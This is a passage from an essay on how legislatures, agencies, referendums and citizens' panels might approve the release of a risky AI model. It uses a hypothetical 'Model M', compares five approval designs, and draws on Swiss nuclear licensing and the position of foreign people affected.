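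Members who voted yes would have their own reasons to play down an accident. They and the developer could also blame each other for the terms, which the developer wrote and the members approved. An independent body should therefore investigate serious accidents, with access to both the committee's and the developer's records.

### Five designs compared

The table applies the tests to five ways of reviewing Model M, on the assumption that the developer keeps the weights private and an agency can check how the model performs.

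| Design | Can members set the terms? | Can outsiders contest the decision? | Do members have reasons to trust the evidence? | Is there a real alternative? | Can the approval end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare yes-or-no vote | No | Mostly by lobbying before the vote | Only if independent experts checked it | Only if the fallback is tolerable | Usually needs a new law |
| Vote with resubmission | Indirectly, by listing changes | Yes, if the developer must answer objections | More, if new tests address the flaws | Yes, if members can wait for a revision | Usually needs a new law |
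| Conditional approval | Partly, through the conditions | Yes, if outsiders can report breaches | More, because later tests can confirm or refute claims | Yes, members can hold back the risky parts | Yes, through suspension or a sunset |
| Amendable bill | Yes, though the developer may decline to release | Yes, by seeking amendments | Only if experts check the amendments too | Yes, members can propose other terms | Yes, with a sunset |
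| Agency licensing | They set general standards, not each model's terms | Yes, through public comment and the courts | More, if the agency tests models itself | Yes, the agency can refuse or ask for changes | Yes, the agency can suspend the licence |

None of the designs passes every test without additional rules. The amendable bill gives members the most control over the agenda, but they can misuse that control. Carpenter recounts how Senator Chauncey Depew slowed a popular proposal for the direct election of US senators by bundling it with federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. An opponent of Model M could similarly attach a provision that its supporters couldn't vote for. Requiring amendments to concern the package would prevent some of this.

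Agency licensing is strongest at letting people contest decisions about one model and get them reversed. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its choice, and people can sue if it doesn't. The weakness of licensing is that developers may help design the tests officials use, a problem Khan also found in OpenAI's blueprint. The legislature should therefore itself approve the limits on acceptable risk and pay for tests that don't depend on the companies.

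For most models, licensing under such standards is probably the best design. A model that raises a new political question should instead go through a bill that legislators can amend, with conditions and an expiry date, because no existing standard will have settled whether the public wants the model. A legislature limited to a yes-or-no vote would gain most from allowing resubmission and attaching conditions, which would also let it correct mistakes after the vote.

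### Switzerland's licences and referendums

Under Switzerland's Nuclear Energy Act of 2003, a company that wants to build a nuclear waste repository needs a general licence from the government, and parliament must approve it. If citizens then collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days, the whole country votes on the licence. The same procedure applied to new nuclear power plants, but no licence for one reached a vote. Companies applied to build three reactors in 2008, and the government suspended the applications after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. In 2017 voters approved, by 58% to 42%, an energy law that barred licences for new nuclear plants.

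The procedure may get its first real use with a repository at Nördlich Lägern, near the German border. The organisation responsible for Swiss nuclear waste applied for a licence in 2024, and any referendum is likely in the early 2030s.

A referendum mainly adds to citizens' power to contest decisions. Citizens who think parliament has given in to lobbyists can challenge its decision without persuading any of its members. Members who expect a referendum also have a reason to look for terms the public will accept. Pettit wants citizens to be able to start referendums, protected from lobbying, on the framework of government.

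However, the vote doesn't give citizens control of the agenda, because they can only accept or reject a licence that others wrote. To set the agenda, Swiss voters can propose an amendment to the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures. In 1990 they used this right to impose a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants, and on the same day they rejected a proposal to give up nuclear power altogether. They could choose this middle course because campaigners had put both options on the ballot.

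A referendum on Model M's package would also make blind deference more likely. A legislator might read the secret evidence or question someone who has, but millions of voters can't. A referendum would also be slow, since collecting signatures alone could take twice as long as a leading model usually keeps its lead. Referendums therefore suit lasting rules, such as whether companies may sell hacking tools, better than the release of one model.

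A citizens' panel could work faster. Ovadya and colleagues favour processes in which a representative group, usually chosen by lot, studies and discusses a question before deciding. A panel of 100 people could spend three weekends on Model M and send the legislature the questions it wanted answered or the terms it preferred. If the panel itself decided, everyone else would have to defer to 100 strangers, the kind of deference Lafont rejects. An advisory panel avoids that problem and gives people outside the legislature a way to raise issues the developer left out.

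### People without a vote

Dahl would give full political rights to all, or at least most, adult permanent residents. Many countries fall short of this standard because they don't let foreign residents vote in national elections. Even a country that met it would give no vote to most of the people Model M could harm, since a pathogen or a cyberattack can cross borders.

Swiss law gives nearby countries a limited say over nuclear sites. The government must involve them when it prepares a licence, and must take their concerns into account as long as this doesn't restrict the project disproportionately. Germans who live near Nördlich Lägern can therefore be heard, though they can't vote in a Swiss referendum. Model M could affect people in any country. If Congress approved the hacking version and an impostor used it against a hospital in Kenya, its patients would have had no representative in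 the debate.

Kenya could ban Model M from its own market, but that would not stop an attacker who used it elsewhere. Congress could give foreign regulators a period to comment, share test results and incident reports with them, and let them ask for a suspension if an attack began. None of this would give them a veto. Giving every government a veto would probably prevent any release, and some governments don't represent their own people.

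An international citizens' panel might help, and Ovadya and colleagues think such processes can work across borders. Early experiments have been narrower. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for its AI, and later used one of those principles to train a model it released. People in other countries could use that model but had no part in choosing the principle.

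At the least, a legislature can require the safety case to count deaths abroad the same way as deaths at home. For Model M, the developer would have to estimate the risk to hospitals everywhere, including those that will never be its customers. Members would have little electoral reason to insist on this, because people abroad can't vote for them.
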